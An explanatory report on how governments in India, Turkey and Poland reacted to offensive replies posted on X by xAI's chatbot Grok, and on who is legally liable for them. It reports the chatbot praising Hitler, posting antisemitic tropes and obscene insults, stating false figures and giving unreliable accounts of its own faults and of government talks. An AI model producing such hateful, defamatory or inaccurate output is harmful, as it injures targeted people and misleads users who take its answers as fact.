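# How India, Turkey, Poland and France responded to statements by the chatbot Grok

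## How Grok's replies on X are produced and who may be liable for them

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI launched in November 2023. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write an answer to almost any question. People use it on its own website and app, and on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. On X, it answers users publicly from its own account, @grok. In 2025, authorities in four countries responded to some of those answers. In March, Indian officials raised the question of who is liable for them. In July, a Turkish court and the Polish government reacted to Grok's insults against politicians, and in November, French prosecutors responded to its posts about Auschwitz.

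### From a tag to a public reply

A public reply starts when a user mentions @grok in a post, usually underneath someone else's, and asks something, often just "is this real?". The model receives that post, the thread around it and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that xAI gives the chatbot and that it reads before every user's question. These instructions can cover tone, format, how far to trust the press and how to handle contentious subjects. The model may also search public posts on X and the wider web before answering, according to X's help page. It then composes its reply word by word. The reply appears beneath the user's post under Grok's name, typically in fewer than 450 characters, according to the fact-checker Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

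The feature that lets users ask Grok for replies on X dates from 7 March 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from its first three months and reports a median response time of 2.68 minutes. Politics figured in 38 percent of the exchanges, and more than half of the requests were in languages other than English. Use grew quickly. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counts more than 7.1 million posts asking Grok for a reply in the last week of August 2025, shortly after xAI opened the feature to users who do not pay. Over the following months, Grok answered about 62 percent of such requests. No staff could read that many replies before they went out. At busy times, only X Premium subscribers now get an answer (Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026).

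Most of Grok's public replies reach very few people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions, and Mei and colleagues found that half the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. The replies that governments acted on were therefore far from typical. But anyone can open or repost a public reply, or take a screenshot that remains after the reply is deleted.

In a private chat, which a user opens from the menu in X or on Grok's own site, only that user sees Grok's answer. A user who then pastes the answer into a post publishes it, whereas a user who prompts a public reply publishes only the question. Much of the law on insult, defamation and hate speech depends on whether a statement has reached other people, so a sentence that is lawful in a private chat can be unlawful in a public reply.

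### What xAI promised

xAI sold Grok from the beginning as less restrained than its competitors. The launch text, which Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes, described a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would take "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". People who hate humour, it added, should not use it. A later slogan on the company's website offered a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". The help page of X still speaks of wit and rebellion, and warns further down that Grok may confidently give incorrect information.

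A company that advertises its chatbot as blunt will find it hard to treat every rude answer as a malfunction. Calling the chatbot "truth-seeking" also encourages readers to take its answers as statements of fact, which a German court later held against the company. But xAI never advertised racial hatred, and it apologised when its chatbot produced it.

### The update of July 2025

xAI can change Grok's answers by training the model again, or it can edit the system prompt. An edit alters behaviour quickly and needs no full update, as an expert told Fortune (2025). It can also go wrong quickly. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

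Over the weekend of 4 July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI rewrote the published instructions. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025) reports that such claims had to be "well substantiated".

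Rewriting the prompt changed Grok's answers to ordinary political questions considerably, though more on some subjects than others. In June Grok had written that more political violence in the United States since 2016 came from the right than from the left, and Musk had called this a "major fail". When The New York Times asked about political violence again after the rewrite, Grok said more of it came from the left. The Decoder, citing the newspaper's tests, reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

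Grok's replies became much worse on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Another user asked why, and Grok described camps and the removal of rights and called the method effective. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler". Around the same time, it sent Polish users obscene insults against their prime minister.

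xAI deleted posts and for a time let Grok answer only with images. That evening it stopped the replies. It said that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. Grok's own account meanwhile blamed "an earlier model iteration", which is not the explanation that the company settled on, and a chatbot's remarks about its own faults are poor evidence in any case. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

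The company's full account came late on Friday, 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. According to xAI, a change to the software around @grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. By mistake it added an old set of instructions to the prompt. xAI tested these line by line and identified three culprits:

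- a line telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct;
- a line telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in the reply;
- a line telling it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI wrote that, together, these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer above its "core values" and to reinforce any leaning the thread already had, including hate speech. This fits how Grok produces public replies, since the model reads the thread before it writes and, if instructed to match it, will reply hatefully to a hateful thread.

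In the statement, xAI admits the point that matters most for liability. Musk had at first mainly blamed users who manipulated the chatbot, but after its own inquiry the company mainly blamed instructions that it had written and its own software had inserted.

The statement leaves a good deal unexplained. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out the next day, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the first of the three lines appears nowhere in the history of system prompts that xAI had published, so outsiders could not check the central claim. The statement also does not explain how discarded instructions got back into use, or mention the "politically incorrect" line of the previous weekend, which was in the published prompt and which xAI seems to have removed soon afterwards, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. Engadget notes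 that some of the Nazi references came without any provocation from users. Mirroring the thread does not obviously explain those. Experts who spoke to Czopek also pointed to the training material, part of which consists of posts on X. A company's own account of events deserves some caution when it is under fire, but this one is at least specific, and nobody has put forward a better-documented cause.

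On 15 July, xAI made a smaller fix to address another weakness, in how the new Grok 4 model used search. When users asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the web and answered with the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis (Willison, 2025). The public collection of prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025, according to the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself.

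### Who owns Grok and X

X and xAI were separate companies when Grok launched, as DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X* noted at the time. In March 2025 xAI took over X at a valuation of $33 billion, according to the news site Glitchwire. A parent company, xAI Holdings, then owned both companies. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes this arrangement as still in place in February 2026.

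On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that his rocket company SpaceX was acquiring xAI, Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. The acquisition included X. In May Musk said that xAI would stop operating as a separate company, and five months after the takeover it adopted the name SpaceXAI, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, Grok's users now contract with another entity, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

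X Internet Unlimited Company, based in Dublin, runs X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and X Corp. runs it everywhere else. An authority that wants to take action over a reply from Grok must therefore decide which of several companies in the same group to address.

### The user, the model maker and the platform

The candidates for liability are the user who prompts Grok, the company that makes the model, and the platform that publishes the answer.

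X tells users in its *Privacy Center* that they are responsible for what they post and create, "including prompts, outputs" and information obtained on X. These terms may settle some questions between X and its users, but they cannot bind a prosecutor or a politician whom Grok has insulted. The argument that the user is responsible is strongest where a user has worked hard to extract an unlawful answer, and much weaker where someone asks about a baseball player's pay and gets a paragraph on genocide. In a Dutch case about sexualised images, xAI and X argued that the user creates the material and merely "uses Grok as a tool". Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) did not decide whether the companies were liable alongside users. The judge held that this question made no difference to an order to stop, because xAI controlled what Grok could do.

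The clearest ruling against the model maker over text comes from Hamburg. On 6 August 2025 Grok told a user that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from German federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money and applied for an injunction. LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, granted it on 23 September, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges reasoned that xAI operated the @grok account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there, even though a machine had written them. They also reasoned that readers would give the statements special weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

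The pattern of use supports the judges on this. Of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues studied, 54.4 percent were requests for information or verification. Yet only 30.4 percent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. The Hamburg order is a limited precedent because it is a preliminary injunction and xAI offered no evidence that the statement was true, as Hogan Lovells' summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, also records. Another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since reasoned similarly, finding that a medical practice could not disown the chatbot on its website as a third party (DLA Piper, 2026). However, that was a consumer case about advertising, and the practice had put the chatbot on its own site.

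The platform's liability is the hardest of the three to determine, because platforms normally have a safe harbour, a legal rule that frees them from liability for what their users post, on conditions that differ by country. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act grants immunity with a few exceptions, including federal criminal law. The European rule is narrower. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that it protects a platform that does not know of the illegal content, or that removes the content promptly after learning of it. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, now contains this rule, and a user's notice can be enough to give the platform knowledge, according to MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok*.

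The rule assumes that someone else supplied the content. It protects services that store or transmit information provided by their users, and Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that generative AI departs from that model. In a public reply, the user supplies a question, but the sentence that breaks the law comes from software that the platform's own corporate group built, instructed and connected to the network. The usual reason for the protection, that a platform cannot vet what millions of strangers write, also does not apply, because the platform can change its own chatbot's instructions or switch the chatbot off, as xAI did on 8 July.

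X could argue that @grok is an account like any other, operated by a different company, and that X merely hosts its posts. The separate operating companies make this arguable on paper. The Amsterdam judge looked instead at how closely the two services are integrated, and barred the X companies from offering Grok for as long as it produced the forbidden images, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €10 million for each company. The ruling rested on data protection and Dutch tort law, so the safe harbour question for written replies remains open.

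The DSA also imposes a duty that does not depend on who authored Grok's replies. The largest platforms, including X, must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that arise from a platform's design or use, under the European Commission's supervision. This duty extends to systems related to the service, and researchers at CREATe said that using the DSA against Grok depends partly on whether it is such a system. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, concludes that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published.

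## India's talks with X, March 2025

India was the first of the four countries where officials had to ask who was responsible for Grok's public replies, a feature then barely a week old. An X user called Toka had asked Grok to list their "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow and engage with each other. When Grok didn't answer, Toka swore at it. On 15 March 2025 Grok posted the list, but opened with a coarse Hindi insult and told Toka to chill, as Lokmat Times' *'Mind Your Grok'* (2025) reports. According to BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India*, Grok later wrote that it had been having fun but "lost control". The response drew two million views. Other users then began provoking the chatbot, and the Delhi police joined in by asking whether it had ever had a traffic ticket.

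The questions soon turned to politics. A satirical account asked who was more honest, Prime Minister Narendra Modi or Rahul Gandhi of the opposition Congress party. Grok took five minutes to pick Gandhi, and other users called it a coward while they waited. *Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that the chatbot cited public perception and Gandhi's lighter "baggage" on transparency, and added that it was not afraid of anyone. Elsewhere Grok wrote that Modi's interviews often seemed scripted. It also called him one of the most communal politicians in the country. In India, "communal" describes someone who sets religious communities against each other.

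Users asked Grok to rate Modi's false statements and to name the influencers who spread propaganda, and it answered the second request by listing mostly right-wing accounts. Supporters of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) responded by asking for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts. Waghre (2025) reports in *X in India* that one of these lists included a stand-up comedian who rarely comments directly on politics. Waghre had the impression that Grok's replies mostly leaned away from the right, though nobody had counted them.

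Grok's candid answers were not always accurate. When Kapoor interviewed the chatbot in April, it said that communal violence had fallen by 7 percent since 2017, but the figures showed a rise. It also gave India's place in a press freedom ranking as 159th in one answer and 150th in another. Apar Gupta, director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kapoor that Grok appeals to people in India because they are afraid to say some things and feel safer putting them to a chatbot as questions.

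### What the ministry did, 19 to 21 March

Nearly everything known about the government's response comes from officials who did not give their names.

The first reports appeared on Wednesday 19 March. According to Storyboard18, the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 reported that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (IT ministry) had asked X to explain Grok's replies and the data used to train it. That evening, Singh (2025), in *Govt seeks clarifications from xAI following controversial responses by Grok*, gave a similar account but said the request had gone to xAI. Sources told the news agency PTI that they were talking to X "to find out why it is happening" and that the ministry was examining the matter. PTI's report, published by The Week as *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*, concerns the Hindi abuse and doesn't mention Modi or training data.

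On 20 March a senior official told the Economic Times that the government was "deeply engaged with X" and hoped for "speedy action". By the evening officials sounded more hesitant. ANI's *Meity has not sent any notice to X or Grok* (2025) quotes government sources as saying that the ministry had sent no notice and was still trying to understand which Indian law Grok was violating. They added that the ministry's earlier advisories to social media companies remained valid.

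*Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (Agrawal, 2025), published in the Hindustan Times on 21 March, reported that an official had again confirmed the contacts, but that there was still no formal communication. The ministry wanted to know why Grok could produce profanity in Indian languages, including Hindi written in Latin letters, and whether the user, the model maker or the platform was responsible. The Wire, citing the Hindustan Times, reported that officials needed to see what users had asked Grok, but that the prompts were not always visible.

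That day, the Times of India quoted official sources as saying that questions which provoke inflammatory replies could lead to criminal action against users and the platform, according to Greater Kashmir's *India may take criminal action against ‘Provocative’ Queries* (2025). The fact-checker Pratik Sinha had just told the BBC that asking Grok questions "will not put anyone in trouble".

Officials told several news organisations that the ministry and X were talking, and both ANI and the Hindustan Times reported that no notice had been sent. The request for information about training data is less certain, because the reports disagree about which company received it and PTI and ANI don't mention it. The threat of prosecution is even less certain, because it traces back to one newspaper, and Waghre notes that the official may simply have been answering a reporter's question. Neither the ministry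 nor xAI replied to Kapoor's emails. Officials said that X was engaging with them, but what X told them has not been made public.

### Grok's account of the talks

Grok posted its own account late on 19 March. "The Indian gov't asked X about my replies & training data today," it wrote, adding that there was "No shutdown—just scrutiny!" Indian news sites including Inc42 and Telangana Today quoted the post.

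The post is probably a repetition of press reports rather than independent confirmation from inside the company. Grok gave the time as 10:24 a.m. Pacific, which is 10:54 p.m. in India, an hour and a half after Singh's story appeared. Grok searches X and the web before it answers, so it would have found such reports easily. In another reply about the affair, quoted by Firstpost, it introduced a point with "Reports say". Nothing suggests that xAI let the model read its correspondence with governments.

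A language model also fills gaps in its information with plausible guesses. The same post included an apparent guess that the government's request "might've caused a brief glitch" in Grok's service. Grok's figures for its own popularity are unreliable for the same reason. Singh printed its estimate of 350,000 to 500,000 questions from India in a week. In April, Grok gave Kapoor a figure of "tens of millions" of interactions with Indian users, which Kapoor could not verify.

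### Sections 79 and 69A of the IT Act

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, is India's safe harbour for intermediaries, the Act's term for platforms and other services that carry other people's content. The lawyer Prashant Mali, quoted in Lokmat Times, summed up its conditions as a duty to act passively and stay out of unlawful activity. Under section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it.

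Grok's public replies fit India's safe harbour rules as badly as they fit the European ones. A platform that loses safe harbour loses a defence, but the authorities must still show that the reply broke some other law. This may be why the officials who spoke to ANI were still looking for a law that the replies had broken.

Section 69A lets the central government order that specific pages, posts or accounts be blocked within the country. The government can do so only on listed grounds, such as national security and public order, which do not include bad language. It must record its reasons in writing, and under rules from 2009 a committee examines each request.

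By 2025 government departments had started using section 79(3)(b) as a second way to get posts removed, with fewer safeguards. Waghre writes that the railways department alone had issued seven such orders since December, over posts about overcrowded trains or vandalism. The Ministry of Home Affairs runs a portal called Sahyog ("cooperation") that sends these notices to platforms automatically. According to Prakash (2025), the government calls the portal essential for tackling harmful content, while X calls it a "censorship portal".

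### X's lawsuit in Karnataka

X challenged this second route in the Karnataka High Court. The court first heard the case briefly on 17 March, according to Newslaundry's *X moves Karnataka HC over takedown orders through govt portal* (2025). The first reports of the ministry's talks came two days later. The case was not about Grok, but the press often covered it together with the talks because both involved the same company and the same Act in the same week. The case was still relevant to Grok because section 79(3)(b) would have been the easiest provision for officials to use if they had wanted X to remove the chatbot's replies.

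X asked the court to declare that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order content blocked, and that they must use section 69A instead. It also asked for protection from any penalty for not joining Sahyog. X relied on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the 2015 judgment in which the Supreme Court upheld section 69A and its safeguards.

The dispute is about the effect of a notice under section 79(3)(b). The government considers it a warning, which a platform may ignore if it is willing to defend the post in court without its immunity. X contends that few companies would take that risk, so the notice works as a blocking order but lacks the safeguards of one.

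Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, by Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, explains that the judge held Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021, which sets out the duty to remove content after a notice, to be a valid due-diligence obligation when read with section 79. The 351-page judgment calls Sahyog "an instrument of public good". The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* objects that the judgment pays only "lip service" to the limits that Article 19, the constitution's free speech guarantee, places on the state. Later that year the ministry amended Rule 3(1)(d), saying it aimed to increase transparency, accountability and safeguards.

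X appealed on 14 November 2025, according to Arvind's *X moves HC against Sahyog portal order* (2025). In March 2026 two judges of the same court asked the government to respond, but they have not ruled. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted X's appeal and three related cases because the government wants it to decide all four itself, Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports. With the stay still in force, judges in Bombay adjourned the related cases there indefinitely on 11 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. No later ruling was known by early December 2026. X has meanwhile asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal, LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports.

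### Bad language or politics

Critics saw the talks as pressure on a chatbot that had embarrassed the ruling party, and they could point to precedents. In November 2023 an answer from Google's chatbot Bard angered the Indian right. In February 2024 its successor, Gemini, wrote that some experts had characterised Modi's policies as fascist. Both times Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, posted that the answer violated the IT Rules, without explaining how. Within weeks of the Gemini answer, the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering "unreliable" AI models in India, but it dropped the demand after widespread criticism.

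In March 2025 the government's position was that X must follow Indian law like anyone else. Officials told The Hindu that they objected mainly to Grok's profanity, and PTI and the Hindustan Times reported the same. Singh's sources, however, tied the request to Grok's statements about Modi and the BJP, and Lokmat Times wrote that the matter had reached the government through the party. Four days passed between the first abusive reply and the first reports of official concern. Grok's political answers spread during those days, which suggests that they may have prompted the concern, but press coverage of the swearing also spread and could explain the delay just as well.

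Waghre's objection to the procedure applies whatever the motive was. A formal order names a law and a post, and the company can contest it in court, as X was doing that month, whereas informal talks produce no order to contest. Waghre was more worried by the hint that users might be prosecuted for their questions, and suspected that the government's mild tone towards X was related to Musk's closeness to the Trump administration and his business plans in India.

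### No known order, and a formal notice in 2026

No notice, blocking order or prosecution over the March replies has become public, and Grok kept answering Indian users. A confidential order remains possible, because Indian law can bar platforms from publishing the orders they receive, as X complained in February 2024. But officials openly told reporters that they had sent nothing, and the matter most likely lapsed.

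The ministry acted very differently on 2 January 2026, during a worldwide scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. It sent X a formal notice under the IT Act and the IT Rules, demanding that the company remove obscene content and report on its measures within 72 hours (News On AIR, 2026; The Wire, 2026). X first answered that it was "in compliance" with Indian law, according to LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). Government sources later said that X had accepted its mistake, blocked around 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, Storyboard18 reported.

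## Turkey's blocking order and Poland's complaint to the EU, July 2025

Turkey and Poland both responded on Wednesday 9 July 2025, about a day after Grok's worst replies. Turkey could use its own blocking law, and a court in Ankara ordered posts blocked inside the country. Poland had to go through the EU, so its digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate X.

### Insults in Turkish and the order of 9 July

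After xAI updated Grok in early July, the chatbot answered some Turkish users' questions with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, according to the Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025), which relied on the pro-government channel A Haber. Other replies insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and the Prophet Muhammad. International coverage mostly described the posts without quoting them, so it is hard to tell whether they contained anything beyond abuse.

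The Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office, acting on its own initiative, asked a criminal court for an access ban over Grok's remarks about "Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet", according to its statement published by the Turkish news site bianet. The court approved the request early on 9 July and sent the order to the telecoms authority, BTK, for enforcement. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace.

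The court blocked only some of Grok's content, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, counted about 50 posts. The first reports overstated the order. Associated Press wrote that the court had banned access to Grok, and bianet called it a nationwide ban. Transport and infrastructure minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu said that Turkey had not yet banned Grok completely but would do so if necessary, and that officials would talk to X.

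The prosecutor's phrase "access ban" probably caused some of the confusion about what the court had blocked. In September, bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* described two July orders: one against Grok as a whole, which nobody carried out, and another against 50 posts. Reuters and Global Voices mention only the order against the posts, so the other may be a mistake carried over from the first reports.

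### The insult laws and Article 8/A

The criminal investigation and the blocking order rest on different laws. The investigation concerns alleged insults to the president, to Atatürk and to religious values, which are crimes in Turkey punishable by up to four years in prison. The court justified the blocking order by the need to protect national security and public order, which are grounds for blocking under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law. A court can block a post on these grounds without finding anyone guilty of insult.

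Article 8/A also lets the authorities block material before a judge has seen it. Turkish officials told the Council of Europe that the authorities can do this in cases they consider urgent, but must ask a criminal judgeship of peace for approval within 24 hours or the block lapses. In Grok's case, the prosecutor went to the court first.

The government says the insult law is necessary to protect the dignity of the president's office, while critics say the authorities often use it to stifle dissent. Global Voices reports, for example, that a court fined the investigative journalist Furkan Karabay the same month for social media posts it found insulting to the president. The case against Grok's posts looks stronger, at least where they consisted of obscenities about a dead woman. But the prosecutor mentioned only insults in the statement and did not explain how they endangered national security.

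Critics also object to the procedure. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*, they say the criminal judgeships of peace, which handle most such requests from prosecutors, act with little transparency or accountability. In *From exception to rule*, Korkut objects that Article 8/A, meant for exceptional cases, is becoming a permanent means of censorship.

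Neither X nor Musk commented publicly on the order at the time. Grok's account posted a statement about blocking hate speech that week, but it did not mention Turkey. Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* reports that Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's Turkish lawyers, confirmed the investigation and wrote that he had never imagined Grok might "face direct criminal prosecution". The prosecutor's statement did not name a suspect. A chatbot cannot stand trial, so prosecutors would have to choose between the user, xAI and X. Indian officials had wondered about the same choice in March.

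X complied with the order, deleting some of the 50 posts and hiding others from users in Turkey. Akdeniz had pointed out that the company usually responded quickly to Turkish demands. In May it had blocked the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and a rival of Erdoğan, though it promised to appeal. No appeal against the Grok order has become public.

### The order against the whole account

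On 11 September 2025 EngelliWeb, a project of Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association that tracks blocked web pages, reported that a court had issued a much broader order. It blocked the entire @grok account under Article 8/A, again citing national security and public order. According to *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025), EngelliWeb did not know which court issued the order. It is also unclear what prompted it.

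The order would have stopped users in Turkey from tagging Grok under a post to get a public reply. Bianet noted that they could still have used the private chatbot built into X.

Turkey's order to block Grok's X account went to internet providers, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. Providers can do little to enforce it because connections to X are encrypted, so they can see that a customer is using X but not which account the customer is reading. To make the account inaccessible, either X has to hide it or the authorities have to block all of X.

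X did not hide the @grok account, which was still accessible in Turkey on 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns*. The order was still unenforced in August 2026, according to an analysis by the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted, reported in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. X has not publicly explained why it complied with the July order but not this one.

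Turkish courts went on blocking individual replies. Expression Interrupted found 12 more in four cases up to August 2026, all blocked on grounds of national security and public order. The cases concerned allegations rather than swearing: that a deputy minister's relative had got a civil service job without the required exam, that another deputy minister was involved in stock market manipulation, that a university had made an irregular appointment, and that another had issued fake diplomas. In the stock market case, an Istanbul court blocked Grok's replies along with 177 news reports and social media posts, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*.

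The analysis dates the first of the four cases to February 2025. If that is right, Akdeniz and others were wrong to believe that the July order was the first against Grok. But users could not ask Grok for public replies until March, so the date may be a mistake.

These later cases support the critics of Article 8/A better than the July order does, because the blocked replies repeated allegations about officials that the press was also reporting. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that trying to stop AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

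The criminal investigation has produced no known result. By early December 2026 neither charges nor a decision to close the case had become public.

### Grok's replies about Donald Tusk

Most of Grok's Polish insults were about Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Notes from Poland reports that on 8 July Grok called him "a fucking traitor" who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU, in a post that drew more than 880,000 views before it was deleted. A typical public reply gets a few dozen views. Another post, with about 15,000 views, accused him in obscene terms of being servile to Angela Merkel and Brussels for years.

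Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative opposition party, regularly claims that Tusk serves German interests. But Grok also insulted a former PiS prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, calling him a "smartass in a suit" who, along with his party, had got rich on EU funds.

At least one user had asked for the tone, requesting an account in the style of a gangster film of a 1980s crisis in Tusk's marriage, which his wife Małgorzata later discussed in a book. Grok responded with obscenities about both of them. The user bears some responsibility for that reply because they chose the subject and style, but a request for a gangster story does not require a chatbot to publish sexual insults about a real woman. Less information is available about the prompts behind the other posts.

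### Gawkowski's remarks and letter

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, responded on the radio station RMF FM on 9 July that hate speech driven by algorithms was reaching a higher level, and that ignoring it was a mistake that "may cost humanity in the future". He also said, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," according to Wlodarczak-Semczuk in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*. He said his ministry would report the matter to the European Commission, which could fine X.

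He also talked about shutting X down in Poland. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s Grok chatbot* quotes him as saying that Poland had "mechanisms" for stopping the platform and that he would not rule out using them if AI could not keep to ethical standards. He did not say which mechanisms.

Poland could not have done this under the DSA. Each EU country has to appoint a national authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to help enforce the law. In May 2025 the Polish government gave this role to the head of its Office of Electronic Communications, but only for technical and organisational tasks such as exchanging information with the Commission, as deputy minister Standerski (2025) told parliament. On 9 January 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let Polish officials block illegal content. Poland did not carry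 out the threat, and Gawkowski was still posting on X in January 2026.

The letter of 9 July to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, was more measured. It asked the Commission to investigate whether X had broken the DSA and to do whatever was needed to protect EU citizens' fundamental rights from further violations, according to Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reports that the letter described Grok's replies as erratic and full of swear words, and many of them as "defamatory". On the radio Gawkowski had talked mainly about insults to politicians, but the letter also covered Grok's antisemitic posts.

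Gawkowski argued in his letter that there was good reason to believe the harm had come about "by design", and pointed to the new instruction about politically incorrect claims. xAI had added that line on purpose, but later that week it blamed other instructions, which it said had got into the prompt by mistake. Whether the harm came about by design or by mistake matters less under the DSA than Gawkowski suggested, because X must assess risks from the functioning of its service as well as from its design.

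xAI did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Poland's plans, and neither X nor xAI is known to have answered Gawkowski publicly.

### What a minister's letter can set in motion

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission may open an investigation when it suspects an infringement, based on its own monitoring or on reliable sources. A government can therefore supply evidence and apply political pressure, but a letter from a minister does not oblige the Commission to act.

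The Commission usually starts by sending the company a request for information. If its suspicions persist, it can open formal proceedings, which may involve interviews, inspections and, in urgent cases, interim measures. It then sets out its preliminary findings, and the company can respond. The case can end with binding commitments from the company or with a decision that the company broke the law, which can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

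Poland tried the same approach again in December 2025. Standerski (2025), in *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*, asked Virkkunen to act over AI-generated videos that urged Poles to leave the EU. The European Commission's list of its main enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no new proceedings against TikTok since the request, but it does show further findings in older cases.

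### Why insults are hard to treat as a systemic risk

Article 34 of the DSA lists the systemic risks that the largest platforms must assess. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, sets out four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

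Illegal content is the easiest of these to establish because other laws already define it. Sexual images of children, for example, are illegal throughout the EU. If a platform's chatbot produces them in large numbers, the Commission can examine whether the platform assessed the risk and tried to reduce it, without first arguing about whether the images are harmful.

The legality of an obscene post about a prime minister is much less clear-cut. It depends on national law and context, and European human rights law protects harsher criticism of politicians than of private individuals. If the post is lawful, the Commission would have to show that such replies harm fundamental rights or public debate on a large scale. Freedom of expression is one of those rights, so the Commission would have to weigh it against the dignity and reputation of the people insulted. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points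 out that there is no settled method for this kind of assessment.

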